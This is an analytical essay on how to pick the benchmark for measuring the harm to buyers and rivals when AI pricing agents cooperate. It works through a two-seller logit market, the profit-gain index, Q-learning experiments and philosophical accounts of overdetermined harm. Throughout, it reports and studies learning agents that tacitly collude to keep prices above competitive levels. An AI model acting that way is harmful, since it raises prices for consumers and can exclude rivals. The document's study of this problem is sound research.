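# Choosing the benchmark for measuring harm to outsiders when AI agents cooperate

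## What it means to measure harm from a benchmark

An AI agent is a program, such as pricing software, that makes decisions for a firm or a person and adjusts them based on the results. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) notes that in a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the vendors had automated their prices. Agents that interact repeatedly can come to cooperate, whether or not anyone intended it, and their cooperation can harm outsiders, who may be buyers, rival firms or the general public. For example, if two shops' pricing programs stop undercutting each other, the shops earn more and their customers pay more.

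*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, describes collusion as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, and adds that no universal definition exists. "At the expense of" implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is the benchmark. We can't say whether a buyer who pays 1.77 for something has lost or gained without specifying that benchmark. There are several serious candidates, and they give different amounts of harm from the same facts, sometimes with opposite signs. Most of the evidence comes from pricing algorithms, partly because a researcher who simulates a market knows its demand and costs and can calculate many of the benchmarks exactly.

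### Harm as a difference between two outcomes

Write W for the welfare of the outsiders, in whatever unit suits the case. Then

harm = W(benchmark) − W(observed).

A positive number means the outsiders are worse off than under the benchmark, and a negative number means they are better off. Before looking at any data, the analyst has to choose how to measure W and which benchmark to put in the first term.

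In ethics, under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into an equation and replaces "without it" with a specified default action. The natural default is a placebo when assessing a drug and ordinary clinical practice when assessing a doctor's negligence. A patient on a mediocre drug may be better off than with a placebo but worse off than under ordinary practice, so whether the drug counts as harming her depends on the default the analyst chooses.

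Unlike the simple subtraction above, their equation counts each person's losses and keeps them separate from other people's gains. Their example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Survival is 80 per cent with both, but the second treatment kills one patient in ten who would have lived without it, and the first kills nobody. Subtracting average survival rates doesn't show this. Averaging causes little error in a market where every price rises, because no buyer gains from that, but if one price rises while another falls, the total can hide some buyers' losses.

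*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) sets a stricter test, under which a person is harmed only if they are worse off than under the alternative and also fall below a default level of utility. Somebody then has to choose another number, the default level. If it is low, a high price can leave buyers worse off than they might have been and still not count as harm.

### A market with two sellers

One small market is enough to show how much the choice matters. Calvano and colleagues built it for their experiments, and later researchers have reused it to test language models. Two agents sell one product each. In every round both post a price, and the share of potential buyers who take product i is

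q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) ÷ [exp((a − p_1)/μ) + exp((a − p_2)/μ) + exp(a_0/μ)].

Economists call this logit demand. The quality a is 2 for both products. The outside option, buying neither, has value a_0 = 0, so the last term in the bracket is 1. The parameter μ, here 1/4, measures how different the products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, the products become interchangeable and the cheaper one gets every sale, but at 1/4 the more expensive seller keeps some customers. Each unit costs c = 1 to supply, so seller i earns (p_i − 1)·q_i. All amounts of money below are per potential buyer per round.

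If both agents charge 1.766, each sells to 41.8 per cent of potential buyers and earns 0.320. The remaining 16.4 per cent buy nothing.

A single round of this, with both prices chosen at the same moment, is the stage game. A one-shot Nash equilibrium is a pair of prices from which neither seller would gain by changing its own price alone. Finding it takes one equation. A seller that raises its price a little earns more on each sale and loses customers at the rate q(1 − q)/μ, and the two effects balance when

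p − c = μ/(1 − q).

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) does this derivation for these parameters and obtains a price of 1.4729, at which each seller serves about 47 per cent of potential buyers.

The monopoly outcome is the pair of prices that maximises the sellers' combined profit. A single owner of both products worries only about customers who leave altogether, not those who switch from one product to the other. In the equation, 1 − 2q replaces 1 − q, and the price rises to about 1.925.

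At 1.766 the two agents are well short of that, but they are not in a one-shot equilibrium. If one of them cut its price to 1.60, its share would rise to 58 per cent and its profit for the round would rise from 0.320 to 0.350, while its rival's profit would fall to 0.230. An agent has no reason to forgo that gain in a single round, but it may have one in a repeated game, where the same stage game is played many times, because the rival can answer today's cut with a low price tomorrow. The folk theorem is the general result that patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in this way.

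The figure of 1.766 comes from an experiment in which Calvano and colleagues let simple trial-and-error learning programs play this market in 1,000 sessions. It is the common price that would give both sellers the average profit those programs ended up with. This simplifies the result, because both programs settled on one identical, constant price in only a little over a quarter of the sessions. The rest ended with unequal prices, cycles, or both.

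### What the buyers lose

Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. For logit demand it has a closed form,

CS = μ·ln(exp((a − p_1)/μ) + exp((a − p_2)/μ) + 1).

The formula behaves as one would want. If seller 1 raises its price by a very small amount, CS falls by that amount times q_1, the share of people who pay it. With no products on sale, the logarithm is ln(1), so CS is zero. Total surplus is CS plus the sellers' profit.

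At a price of 1.766, the exponent (2 − 1.766)/0.25 is 0.936, and exp(0.936) is 2.550. The two products contribute 5.100 and the outside option adds 1, which makes 6.100. The logarithm of 6.100 is 1.808, and a quarter of that is 0.452. The other rows of the table repeat these steps with other prices. The last column gives the harm to buyers at 1.766 with that row as the benchmark.

| Outcome | Price | Share who buy | Consumer surplus | Sellers' profit | Total surplus | Harm at 1.766 |
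|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prices at cost | 1.000 | 99.1% | 1.176 | 0.000 | 1.176 | 0.724 |
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 1.473 | 94.3% | 0.715 | 0.446 | 1.161 | 0.263 |
| Observed | 1.766 | 83.6% | 0.452 | 0.640 | 1.092 | – |
| Monopoly (one owner, both products) | 1.925 | 73.0% | 0.327 | 0.675 | 1.002 | −0.125 |
| One seller, one product | 1.802 | 68.8% | 0.291 | 0.552 | 0.843 | −0.161 |
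| Neither product | – | 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.452 |

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on two of these rows. It uses the same market with 100 potential buyers instead of one, and reports a consumer surplus of 71.5 at the Nash price and 32.7 at the monopoly price.

Only the benchmark changes from row to row, while the agents and their prices stay the same. Those prices cost buyers 0.724 if buyers were entitled to goods at cost, almost three times the 0.263 they cost if buyers were entitled only to the prices two self-interested sellers would have charged in a single round. Buyers are 0.125 better off than they would be if a single owner sold both products. They are better off by a larger amount compared with a world in which one of the two sellers had never existed, and by the largest amount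 compared with a world with neither.

Price explains little of the buyers' gain in the row with one seller. A lone seller would charge 1.802, hardly more than the agents' price of 1.766. If it charged exactly 1.766, consumer surplus would still be only 0.317, since some buyers would have lost the product they preferred. Of the buyers' gain of 0.161, then, about 0.135 comes from having a second product to choose from and about 0.025 from the lower price. It is fair to credit the agents with the whole 0.161 only if the second product would not have been on sale without them.

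The choice of W also matters. Moving from the Nash price to 1.766 reduces buyers' surplus by 0.26 and increases sellers' surplus by 0.19. The remaining 0.07 is lost because some purchases no longer happen. Harm measured by total surplus would therefore be 0.07, rather than the 0.26 that buyers lose. The gap is wider in another market that Bichler and colleagues study, where the cheapest seller serves all 1,000 buyers and each will pay up to 0.36 for the good. Any price up to 0.36 only divides a fixed surplus of 260 per round, so harm measured by total surplus is zero even when the price leaves buyers with nothing.

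A benchmark also has to be calculated for the current market. When Garra added a third seller that drew its price at random from a narrow band around 1.473, the one-shot Nash equilibrium price for the two original agents fell to about 1.389 and their monopoly price to about 1.563. A price of 1.43 would be below the Nash price in the old market but above it in the new one.

### The profit-gain index

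Research on pricing algorithms often leaves consumer surplus out and reports a ratio. Calvano and colleagues define the profit-gain index as

Δ = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and π_M the monopoly profit. At 1.766 this is (0.320 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.85. Zero means one-shot Nash profits and one means monopoly profits.

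The index is convenient because it has no units and allows comparisons between markets of different sizes, but it has a built-in benchmark that readers can easily forget. If the zero point were pricing at cost, where profit is nil, the same agents would score 0.95. Garra's version of Δ uses prices where Calvano and colleagues use profits, and at a price of 1.766 it is only 0.65. Profit climbs steeply just above the Nash price and flattens near the monopoly price, so sellers collect most of the available gain well before prices reach the monopoly level.

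Neither version measures harm to outsiders. At a price of 1.766, buyers have lost about 68 per cent of what they would lose if the price rose from the Nash level to the monopoly level, which is close to the price index and well below the profit index. The profit index has a worse problem at high prices. Profit peaks at 1.925 and then declines, so a price of about 2.08 gives the same Δ of 0.85 as 1.766, even though consumer surplus is 0.225, half as much. This hardly matters in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, because prices rarely got as high as the monopoly level. It can matter elsewhere, because in two of the set-ups that Bichler and colleagues tried, language-model agents priced above the monopoly level and left buyers with less than a monopolist would have.

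### The families of benchmark

The candidates differ in what they hold fixed and in how much an analyst must know to compute them.

- The one-shot Nash equilibrium is what self-interested agents would do if each round stood alone, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes it as the baseline of the literature on algorithmic collusion.
- Prices at cost, or more generally the social optimum, are the best outcome by a stated measure of welfare, whether or not any seller would choose it.
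- An equilibrium of the repeated game can also serve, provided that there is a rule for picking one out of the many.
- Where firms choose a pricing program and its settings rather than individual prices, the benchmark can be the equilibrium of that earlier choice.
- A regret standard compares what each agent earned with what it would have earned under a specified alternative, such as the best single action in hindsight, with everyone else's play unchanged; Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the algorithms that drive this shortfall towards zero.
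- A but-for world is the actual market minus one specified thing, which may be the agents themselves or only their cooperation, and the analyst usually has to estimate it from market data.

### What gets called collusion

Economists call a price supracompetitive when it is above the competitive level, so the term's meaning depends on which price counts as competitive. Much of this literature uses the one-shot Nash price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), which studies a logit market of the same type, explicitly calls it the competitive price. In the running market, the one-shot Nash price is 1.473, which is 47 per cent above cost. A reader who thinks competition drives prices down to cost would call even that price supracompetitive.

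*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) makes the convention a rule by defining competitive prices as those that result from an equilibrium of the stage game. An equilibrium of the repeated game that is not also an equilibrium of the stage game is non-competitive. Collusion is then a special case of non-competitive behavior, since it requires at least two parties whose choices helped bring about the outcome. Calvano and colleagues also require more than high prices as proof of collusion. There must be a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps each seller from cutting its price, because without one the high prices may simply come from programs that have failed to learn what is profitable.

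Two people can therefore agree on the benchmark and the harm and still disagree about whether to call it collusion. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports such a case. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and four colleagues showed that a seller who picks prices at random from a fixed list, weighted towards high ones, can lead a well-behaved learning algorithm to raise its prices too. The first seller never reacts to the second, so it cannot make threats, yet both earn well at buyers' expense. Roth takes this as a sign of how hard it is to decide what a regulator should forbid. Hartline accepts that the prices are non-competitive but denies that they are collusive, because only one of the two sellers is behaving non-competitively.

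Hartline has the better argument about what to call "collusion", at least if the word is to keep meaning something that a single firm can decline to join. But buyers lose the same amount whatever we call it, and a regulator who looks only for collusion will miss that loss.

Changing the benchmark can also change whether behavior counts as collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats firms' choice of parameters for their learning programs as a game between the firms. In the equilibrium of that game, the programs earn slightly more than the competitive profit, defined as the profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. The paper concludes that the firms are still not colluding, because each has chosen its parameters as a near-best response to the other's.

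## Deciding whose losses count and what the comparison removes

Choosing W means deciding whose welfare counts, and choosing a benchmark often means deciding which features of the actual world to leave out. Either decision can turn a measured loss into a measured gain.

### Whose welfare to count

In a pricing case, buyers are the obvious outsiders, and consumer surplus is the obvious way to measure their losses. A rival that takes no part in the cooperation is also an outsider, and its interests often conflict with the buyers'. In Garra's version of the market with a third seller, suppose that seller holds its price at 1.473. If the two agents raise their prices from 1.389 (their one-shot Nash price) to 1.563 (their joint monopoly price), consumer surplus falls from 0.869 to 0.758. The third seller gains some of their customers, and its profit rises from 0.121 to 0.188. Buyers lose 0.111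 and the rival gains 0.067, so an analyst who adds all the outsiders together reports harm of only 0.044.

The gains and losses reverse if the agents cooperate to hurt the rival. If both cut their prices from 1.389 to 1.20, buyers gain 0.148 and the third seller loses 0.054, at least until it leaves the market. A single total for "outsiders" would hide the conflict in both cases, so it is better to report each group separately. Total surplus also adds in the agents' own profit, which can offset outsiders' losses.

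Using the agents' gains to measure harm to outsiders, as the profit-gain index does, assumes that the money comes from someone else, but it may not come from the buyers.

### A market where sellers and buyers can both gain

Zhao and Berman (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, moved the running market, with the same quality, costs and μ, onto a shopping site modelled on Amazon. The site auctions one sponsored position at the top of its search results and lists both products below it. A fraction θ of consumers find searching so burdensome that they consider only the sponsored product, while the rest consider both. Each seller chooses a price and an advertising bid.

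The competitive benchmark here is the one-shot joint Nash equilibrium in prices and bids. Its price rises with θ because the sponsored position becomes more valuable, sellers bid more for it, and advertising adds to the cost of a sale. Two sellers who colluded perfectly would bid almost nothing, since one of them gets the position anyway. Their price falls as θ rises because more buyers see only one product and will leave if they don't like it.

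The paper proves that the competitive and collusive prices must cross at some value of θ. With these parameters and no sales commission, its equations put the crossing at a θ of roughly 0.7 and a price of about 1.84. The same equations give the two extremes:

| Share who see only the sponsored product | Sellers' conduct | Price | Consumer surplus | Sellers' joint profit | Advertising spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
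| θ = 0 | Competition | 1.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0 |
| θ = 0 | Full collusion | 1.93 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0 |
| θ = 1 | Competition | 2.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| θ = 1 | Full collusion | 1.80 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0 |

At θ = 1, a competing seller's price of 2.10 consists of 1 for the product, about 0.68 for advertising and 0.42 of margin. A colluding seller charges 1.80 and keeps 0.80. Collusion more than triples sellers' profit and more than doubles buyers' surplus, but the site loses its advertising income. Zhao and Berman find that when the site also takes a commission on sales, the extra sales can make up for this loss.

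Perfect collusion is only a limiting case, so Zhao and Berman simulated what learning programs do. They used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that produced the 1.766 in the running example, and gave each program 15 possible prices and 10 possible bids. Each program received both sellers' last prices and its own last bid, but not its rival's bid. They ran 1,000 sessions for every value of θ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

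With θ at zero, the programs charged about 1.70 against a competitive price of 1.47, much as in earlier experiments, and collected about 80 per cent of the possible gain in profit. At high values of θ, they learned to keep their bids low, prices fell below the competitive level, and the programs collected only 30 to 40 per cent of the possible gain.

Sellers made more profit than under competition at every value of θ. The profit-gain index is therefore positive both where buyers lose and where they gain, so it is impossible to tell from the index alone whether buyers were harmed.

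It is much less certain how often real markets fall on the favorable side of the crossing. Zhao and Berman collected data on 2,382 Amazon search terms, estimated search costs from how sales vary with a product's position on the page, and inferred algorithm use from how sellers' prices move together. Among terms with high search costs, those with heavy algorithm use had average prices about $25 lower, after controlling for product category. Among terms with low search costs, the difference was close to zero. This is a correlation between two estimated quantities, and products that attract pricing software may differ in other ways. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, Berman said that advertising matters more for goods such as toothpaste and toilet paper, and that people compare electronics much more.

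In *Discussion*, a set of slides on an earlier draft, Misra called the Amazon estimates very reliant on assumptions and suggested using data on clicks instead. Misra also estimated that Q-learning would need around 100 million rounds, during which consumers' tastes would have to stay the same. Even at one price change a second, that would take over three years. The simulations are good evidence that sellers' gain can fail to track buyers' loss, which is enough for the argument about proxies, but they are weaker evidence that this happens on Amazon.

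The buyers' gain also depends on keeping the advertising auction in the benchmark. At θ = 1, sellers who could not bid would charge 1.80 even when competing, since each would be a monopolist over the buyers who happened to see its product. Programs that settle on prices between 1.80 and 2.10 leave buyers better off than competition with the auction but worse off than competition without it.

### Three things the comparison can remove

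In this version of the running market, there is no advertising, and human managers set the prices before the two shops installed their pricing agents. Under the managers, both shops charged 1.65 and consumer surplus was 0.552, compared with 0.452 at the agents' price of 1.766.

The comparison can remove the agents altogether, so that the managers set prices again. It can remove only the agents' cooperation, leaving two programs that each set prices as if every round stood alone. It can also remove one agent and keep the other, which requires an assumption about how the remaining seller reacts.

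| What the comparison removes | What happens instead | Prices | Consumer surplus | Harm at 1.766 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | The managers return | 1.65 and 1.65 | 0.552 | 0.100 |
| Cooperation only | Both agents charge the one-shot Nash price | 1.473 and 1.473 | 0.715 | 0.263 |
| One agent | Its manager returns, the other agent doesn't react | 1.65 and 1.766 | 0.507 | 0.055 |
| One agent | Its manager returns, the other agent follows | 1.65 and 1.65 | 0.552 | 0.100 |
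| One agent | Its manager matches the other agent's price | 1.766 and 1.766 | 0.452 | 0 |
| One agent and its product | The other seller charges its monopoly price | 1.802 | 0.291 | −0.161 |

The first two rows differ by 0.163 because the managers were already charging well above the one-shot Nash price, perhaps because they had an understanding of their own. Removing the agents restores the managers' prices, so the 0.100 measures only the harm the software added. If the managers had charged 1.80, removing the agents would have made buyers worse off by 0.028, while the figure for cooperation would have stayed at 0.263.

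Both figures are correct. The first is relevant to deciding whether shops should use these agents, and the second to deciding whether agents already in use should be made to compete.

### When no single agent makes a difference

The zero in the fifth row is a standard problem in the philosophy of harm. The counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna puts it in *Harm* (2015), compares what happened with the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur.

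Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, give the usual counterexample. Two people independently shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would still have died if one of them had not fired, so by this account neither shooting harmed him. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The same problem arises in larger groups. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, describes five people stabbing Julius Caesar at once, where Caesar would still have died if any one of them had not stabbed him.

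Suppose the managers of the two shops had settled at a price of 1.65 because each matched the other's price. Suppose also that either agent alone would have raised its shop's price to 1.766, and that the other shop's manager would have matched it. Removing one agent then changes neither price. Each manager can truthfully say that their own shop's agent made buyers no worse off, yet buyers are 0.100 worse off than when neither shop had an agent.

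A popular reply is to assess the group as a whole. In the version that Carlson and colleagues call the minimal plurality account, several events together harm a person if she would have been better off had none of them occurred, and if the same is not true of any smaller set of them. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing during the shooting. Applied to the shops, the account gives the natural answer that the two agents together harm buyers by 0.100.

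Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects that even the group makes no difference. The example stipulates that if one agent had been missing, the other would still have been there. The nearest world where the shops don't both have agents is therefore one where a single shop does, and the price there is still 1.766. The group reply implicitly uses a more distant world, where neither shop has an agent, as its comparison. Petersson would keep the counterfactual account and accept that nobody harmed anyone, individually or together. He thinks this is less shocking than it sounds, because an act can be wrong, and the person who did it can share responsibility, even if the act doesn't count as a harm.

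In other cases, removing one agent at a time counts the same loss twice. Carlson and colleagues imagine two people who each inject a victim with a substance that is harmless alone but deadly in combination with the other. If the shops' agents likewise needed each other to keep the price up, removing either would bring both prices back to 1.65. Each agent would then be responsible for 0.100, and the total of 0.200 would be twice what buyers lost. Oddly, the minimal plurality account also implies that the pair does no harm, because each member already counts as doing harm individually.

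The philosopher Neil Feit widened the account so that any collection of harmful groups is harmful too. Carlson and colleagues give the counterexample of a man who takes two painkillers when one would have cured his headache without giving him heartburn. He would have been better off skipping one pill, whichever it was, so each pill harms him and, by Feit's rule, so does the pair. But he would have been worse off skipping both, so the pair also benefits him. They conclude that harming someone means affecting her well-being for the worse, and that no purely counterfactual test captures this. On a causal account, such as the one in *What it means for an event to harm*, an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off, which in that paper means worse off than before, when the figure for buyers was 1.65.

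Derek Parfit, who had first proposed looking at what people do together, later withdrew the proposal. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) pictures each agent on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. In an overdetermined case, both agents stand in a flat valley, and neither can climb by moving alone. He now thought that consequentialists never needed to appeal to joint effects. On his account, what a person should do depends on the expected effects of that person's own act, given the evidence. A shop that saw a 50% chance of its rival installing an agent should then expect its own installation to cause buyers an expected loss of 0.050, half of 0.100.

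Parfit's approach suits a shop deciding in advance, but the group comparison is better for measuring harm after the fact. Petersson's objection barely weakens that comparison, because an analyst can specify the world in which both agents are missing rather than use whichever world is nearest. The objection does show that "without the agents" has to mean without any of them. It also shows that the result, 0.100, belongs to the group, and that figure doesn't show how to divide the harm between two shops.

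### Harm as falling short of an entitlement

A rival view sets the benchmark by what people were entitled to instead of what would have happened. The best-developed discussion concerns threats and offers, and starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a threat would leave the recipient worse off than a baseline and an offer would not, so any conditional proposal can be read as either until someone fixes the baseline.

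Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with the daily beatings, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Where the two baselines diverge, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, which here makes the proposal a threat. The same rule can favor the usual course of events, as in his case, recounted in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, of a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 and one day also demands a disagreeable task.

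The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) illustrates Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick's baseline with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. If that is right, a fall from 0.552 to 0.452 isn't enough to give buyers a grievance. They also need some claim to the old price or to the process that produced it.

Later writers proposed grounds for such a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Wertheimer compares the recipient's position with what it ought to be, which often depends on rights. David Zimmerman notes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that some who accept a moral baseline will object to basing it on prior rights alone and will want to consider overall utility too. His own baseline is what the recipient could have had without the proposer's interference. By this standard, an employer who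 offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island makes a coercive offer if the employer also stops anyone from building boats.

Zimmerman's test extends easily to markets with excluded rivals. Suppose the two agents are keeping out a third seller that would charge 1.473. If that seller were present and the agents still charged 1.766, consumer surplus would be 0.666. The exclusion alone therefore reduces consumer surplus by 0.214, however one judges the agents' prices.

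An entitlement baseline has a clear advantage in overdetermined cases, because the harm it measures does not depend on how many agents would have been enough to cause it. If buyers are entitled to 0.552, a price of 1.766 leaves them 0.100 short. The drawback is that people often disagree about what buyers are entitled to. At that price, the harm is 0.724 if buyers are owed goods at cost, and zero if they are owed only the freedom to walk away.

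### How the purpose settles both choices

Thieme argues in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit* that situations raise particular questions and that only some alternatives are relevant to each. Whether or not this is right as a theory of harm, it is good practical advice, because the reason for measuring often determines whose losses to count and what the comparison should remove.

An authority screening markets for ones worth investigating needs a measure that is easy to compute, and it can tolerate false alarms. Sellers' profits may be enough for a first screen. But where sellers also bid for advertising, high profits may come from lower costs that also benefit buyers, so the authority should check buyers' surplus next. Because it is looking for cooperation, its benchmark should be the same market with cooperation removed.

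Damages are owed to particular people, so the losses of buyers who sue shouldn't be offset by the gains of a rival or of other buyers. The comparison should remove the wrongful conduct and leave everything lawful in place. If the wrong was the cooperation, buyers in the running example can ask for 0.263. If the wrong was using the software at all, they can ask for 0.100, but someone would have to estimate that figure from market data because nobody observes the prices managers would have set without the software. In either case, the comparison must remove the whole group's conduct at once. Otherwise, two shops whose agents were each sufficient to cause the harm would owe nothing, since removing either one alone would leave the harm in place.

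The difference in harm between two agent designs does not depend on the benchmark, though it does depend on the choice of W. If design A leads to a price of 1.766 and design B to 1.65, then harm under A minus harm under B is W(B) − W(A), and buyers are 0.100 better off with B whatever the benchmark. The percentage reduction in harm does depend on the benchmark. Switching from A to B removes 38 per cent of the harm measured from the one-shot Nash price, but 14 per cent of the harm measured from cost.

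## Using the one-shot Nash equilibrium

When the comparison removes only the cooperation between the two shops' agents, the benchmark price in the running market is 1.473. That figure depends on demand, costs and an assumption about what sellers choose in each round. An error in any of these changes the measured harm.

### Computing the two ends of the scale

The analyst first writes down the stage game, which specifies who the sellers are, what each one chooses, and how their choices determine sales and profit. The analyst then finds choices that are best responses to each other and the choices that maximise joint profit, and places the observed outcome between the two.

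In the running market, a small rise in p_1 changes seller 1's profit at the rate

q_1 − (p_1 − c)·q_1(1 − q_1)/μ.

Setting this to zero, with both sellers at the same price, gives the condition p − c = μ/(1 − q) and the price of 1.473.

The sellers reach the same answer if they take turns choosing their best responses. Suppose seller 2 charges the monopoly price of 1.925. Seller 1's best response is 1.662, seller 2's best response to that is 1.555, and the next two are 1.508 and 1.488. The cuts keep shrinking, and the price settles at 1.473. It stays well above cost because some buyers prefer the rival's product, and a cut large enough to attract them would lose too much margin on existing customers.

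For a single owner of both products, the rate has an extra term, (p_2 − c)·q_1·q_2/μ, for customers who switch to product 2. This term is what turns 1 − q into 1 − 2q in the condition. With the logit shares and the numbers filled in, the monopoly condition becomes

p − 1 = 0.25 + 0.5·exp(4(2 − p)).

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution, at about 1.925.

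Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report the same two prices and suggest scanning a range of prices to check whether any seller could gain by deviating. This check is useful even after solving the equations, because a zero derivative shows only that small price changes don't increase a seller's profit.

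### The experiment behind the observed price

Each of the Q-learning programs that produced the price of 1.766 keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, with one entry for every price it could charge in every situation it could face. Calvano and colleagues gave the programs 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, slightly below the Nash price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. The programs remember one round, so a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. There are 225 such pairs, so each table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

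After each round, a program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new entry = (1 − α)·old entry + α·(profit + δ·best entry in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, is the weight on the next round's profit relative to this round's. At first the programs choose prices at random, and the parameter β sets how quickly the random choices become less frequent.

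Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of 100 values of α and 100 values of β. They stopped a session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, typically after between 400,000 and several million rounds.

The average profit-gain index Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on α and β. In the most closely studied setting, it was 85 per cent, with a standard deviation across sessions of 11 percentage points. In about half of those sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other's strategy along the path they followed, and the average shortfall from a best response was only 0.2 per cent of profit. The index fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

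Calvano and colleagues also ran the programs under conditions where cooperation could not be profitable. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to future profits, Δ fell to 16 per cent. It then rose slightly as δ fell further, which they attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. They report a Δ of 18.5 per cent for programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a rival's earlier price cut. These programs played the one-shot equilibrium in 27 per cent of sessions and otherwise came close to it.

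The result for programs without memory depends on how they explore. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) put memoryless Q-learners in a market with the same demand and costs, but had them keep choosing random prices at a constant rate. At moderate rates, the index could be well above what the limited list of prices would explain. A low score in a control run therefore does not show that memoryless learners in general would score low.

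### Why high prices do not prove collusion

Calvano and colleagues needed these controls because of an earlier result. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learners choosing quantities produced less than the one-shot equilibrium amount, which raised the price. But output was even lower when the Q-learners were short-sighted and had no memory. Such Q-learners cannot cooperate for the sake of future profit, so they had more likely failed to learn what was profitable.

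The distinction matters in practice because a firm would probably soon replace a program that set prices badly, but would have good reason to keep one that earned high profits through a near-optimal strategy.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) skips this step and asserts that profits above the Nash level require collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) gives a counterexample. Suppose each of two firms wrongly believes that the other will match whatever price it sets. Each then does best by charging the cartel price, and since each sees the other charging the same price, neither sees anything that contradicts its belief. In the running market, this mistake would put both prices at 1.925 and Δ at 1, without any agreement or threat.

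Even the evidence of punishment in the original experiment is now in dispute. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a round and saw the other respond with a cut before both returned to their old prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced this pattern and the high prices in 1,024 pairs of programs. But the programs responded in much the same way to a forced price increase, which is odd if the response is meant to deter price cuts. A program that played the best possible strategy against its partner would also have earned 17.5 per cent more on average, compared with 0.2 per cent in the original experiment, though the training rules differed somewhat.

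The price level is therefore much better established than its cause. In the replication, prices averaged 67 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, or about 1.775.

### The case for this benchmark

An analyst can compute the one-shot Nash equilibrium from demand, costs and the rules of a single round, without knowing how patient the sellers are, what they remember or what they believe about each other. No seller has to pass up a profitable price change to stay at this equilibrium. Playing it in every round is also always an equilibrium of the repeated game. If both sellers charge 1.473 in every round regardless of what has happened before, neither can gain by doing anything else.

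Hartline defines competitive prices by the stage game and considers the economics literature unambiguous on this. In his view, getting competitive prices requires curbing firms' optimisation over the whole repeated game, even though that behavior may be perfectly rational.

The running market suits this benchmark well. The equilibrium is unique when sellers can choose any price, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* shows that even weaker assumptions about the sellers lead close to it. A price is dominated if some other price earns more whatever the rival charges. Once the analyst removes all dominated prices, others become dominated and can be removed in turn. For a symmetric two-seller logit market with a finite list of prices, the paper proves that repeating this step removes every price more than two steps from the Nash price. Sellers who reason this way therefore end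 up near 1.473 without having to guess each other's price correctly. Deng and colleagues also found that two learning methods based on neural networks set prices that clustered around the Nash price.

The case for this benchmark is weaker when sellers have private information. Suppose both shops receive forecasts of busy days and charge more on those days. An analyst who calculates the Nash level from average demand will find prices above it on busy days, even if each shop is only responding to its own forecast. Hartline raises this problem in his review, and adds that no known method can find a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game and that a regulator often can't observe costs. For these reasons he prefers to judge individual sellers by their regret.

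Comparing price levels can also miss cooperation altogether. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs a case where sellers profit by coordinating which prices they charge at the same time, while each seller's prices, taken separately, have the same distribution as under competition. A test for prices above the benchmark therefore flags these sellers no more often than it flags honest ones.

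### How the list of prices moves the index

Q-learning needs a finite list of prices, and the list in this experiment doesn't include 1.473. The nearest prices are 1.466 and 1.505. Calvano and colleagues note that Δ is about −2 per cent if both sellers charge 1.466 and about 12 per cent if both charge 1.505.

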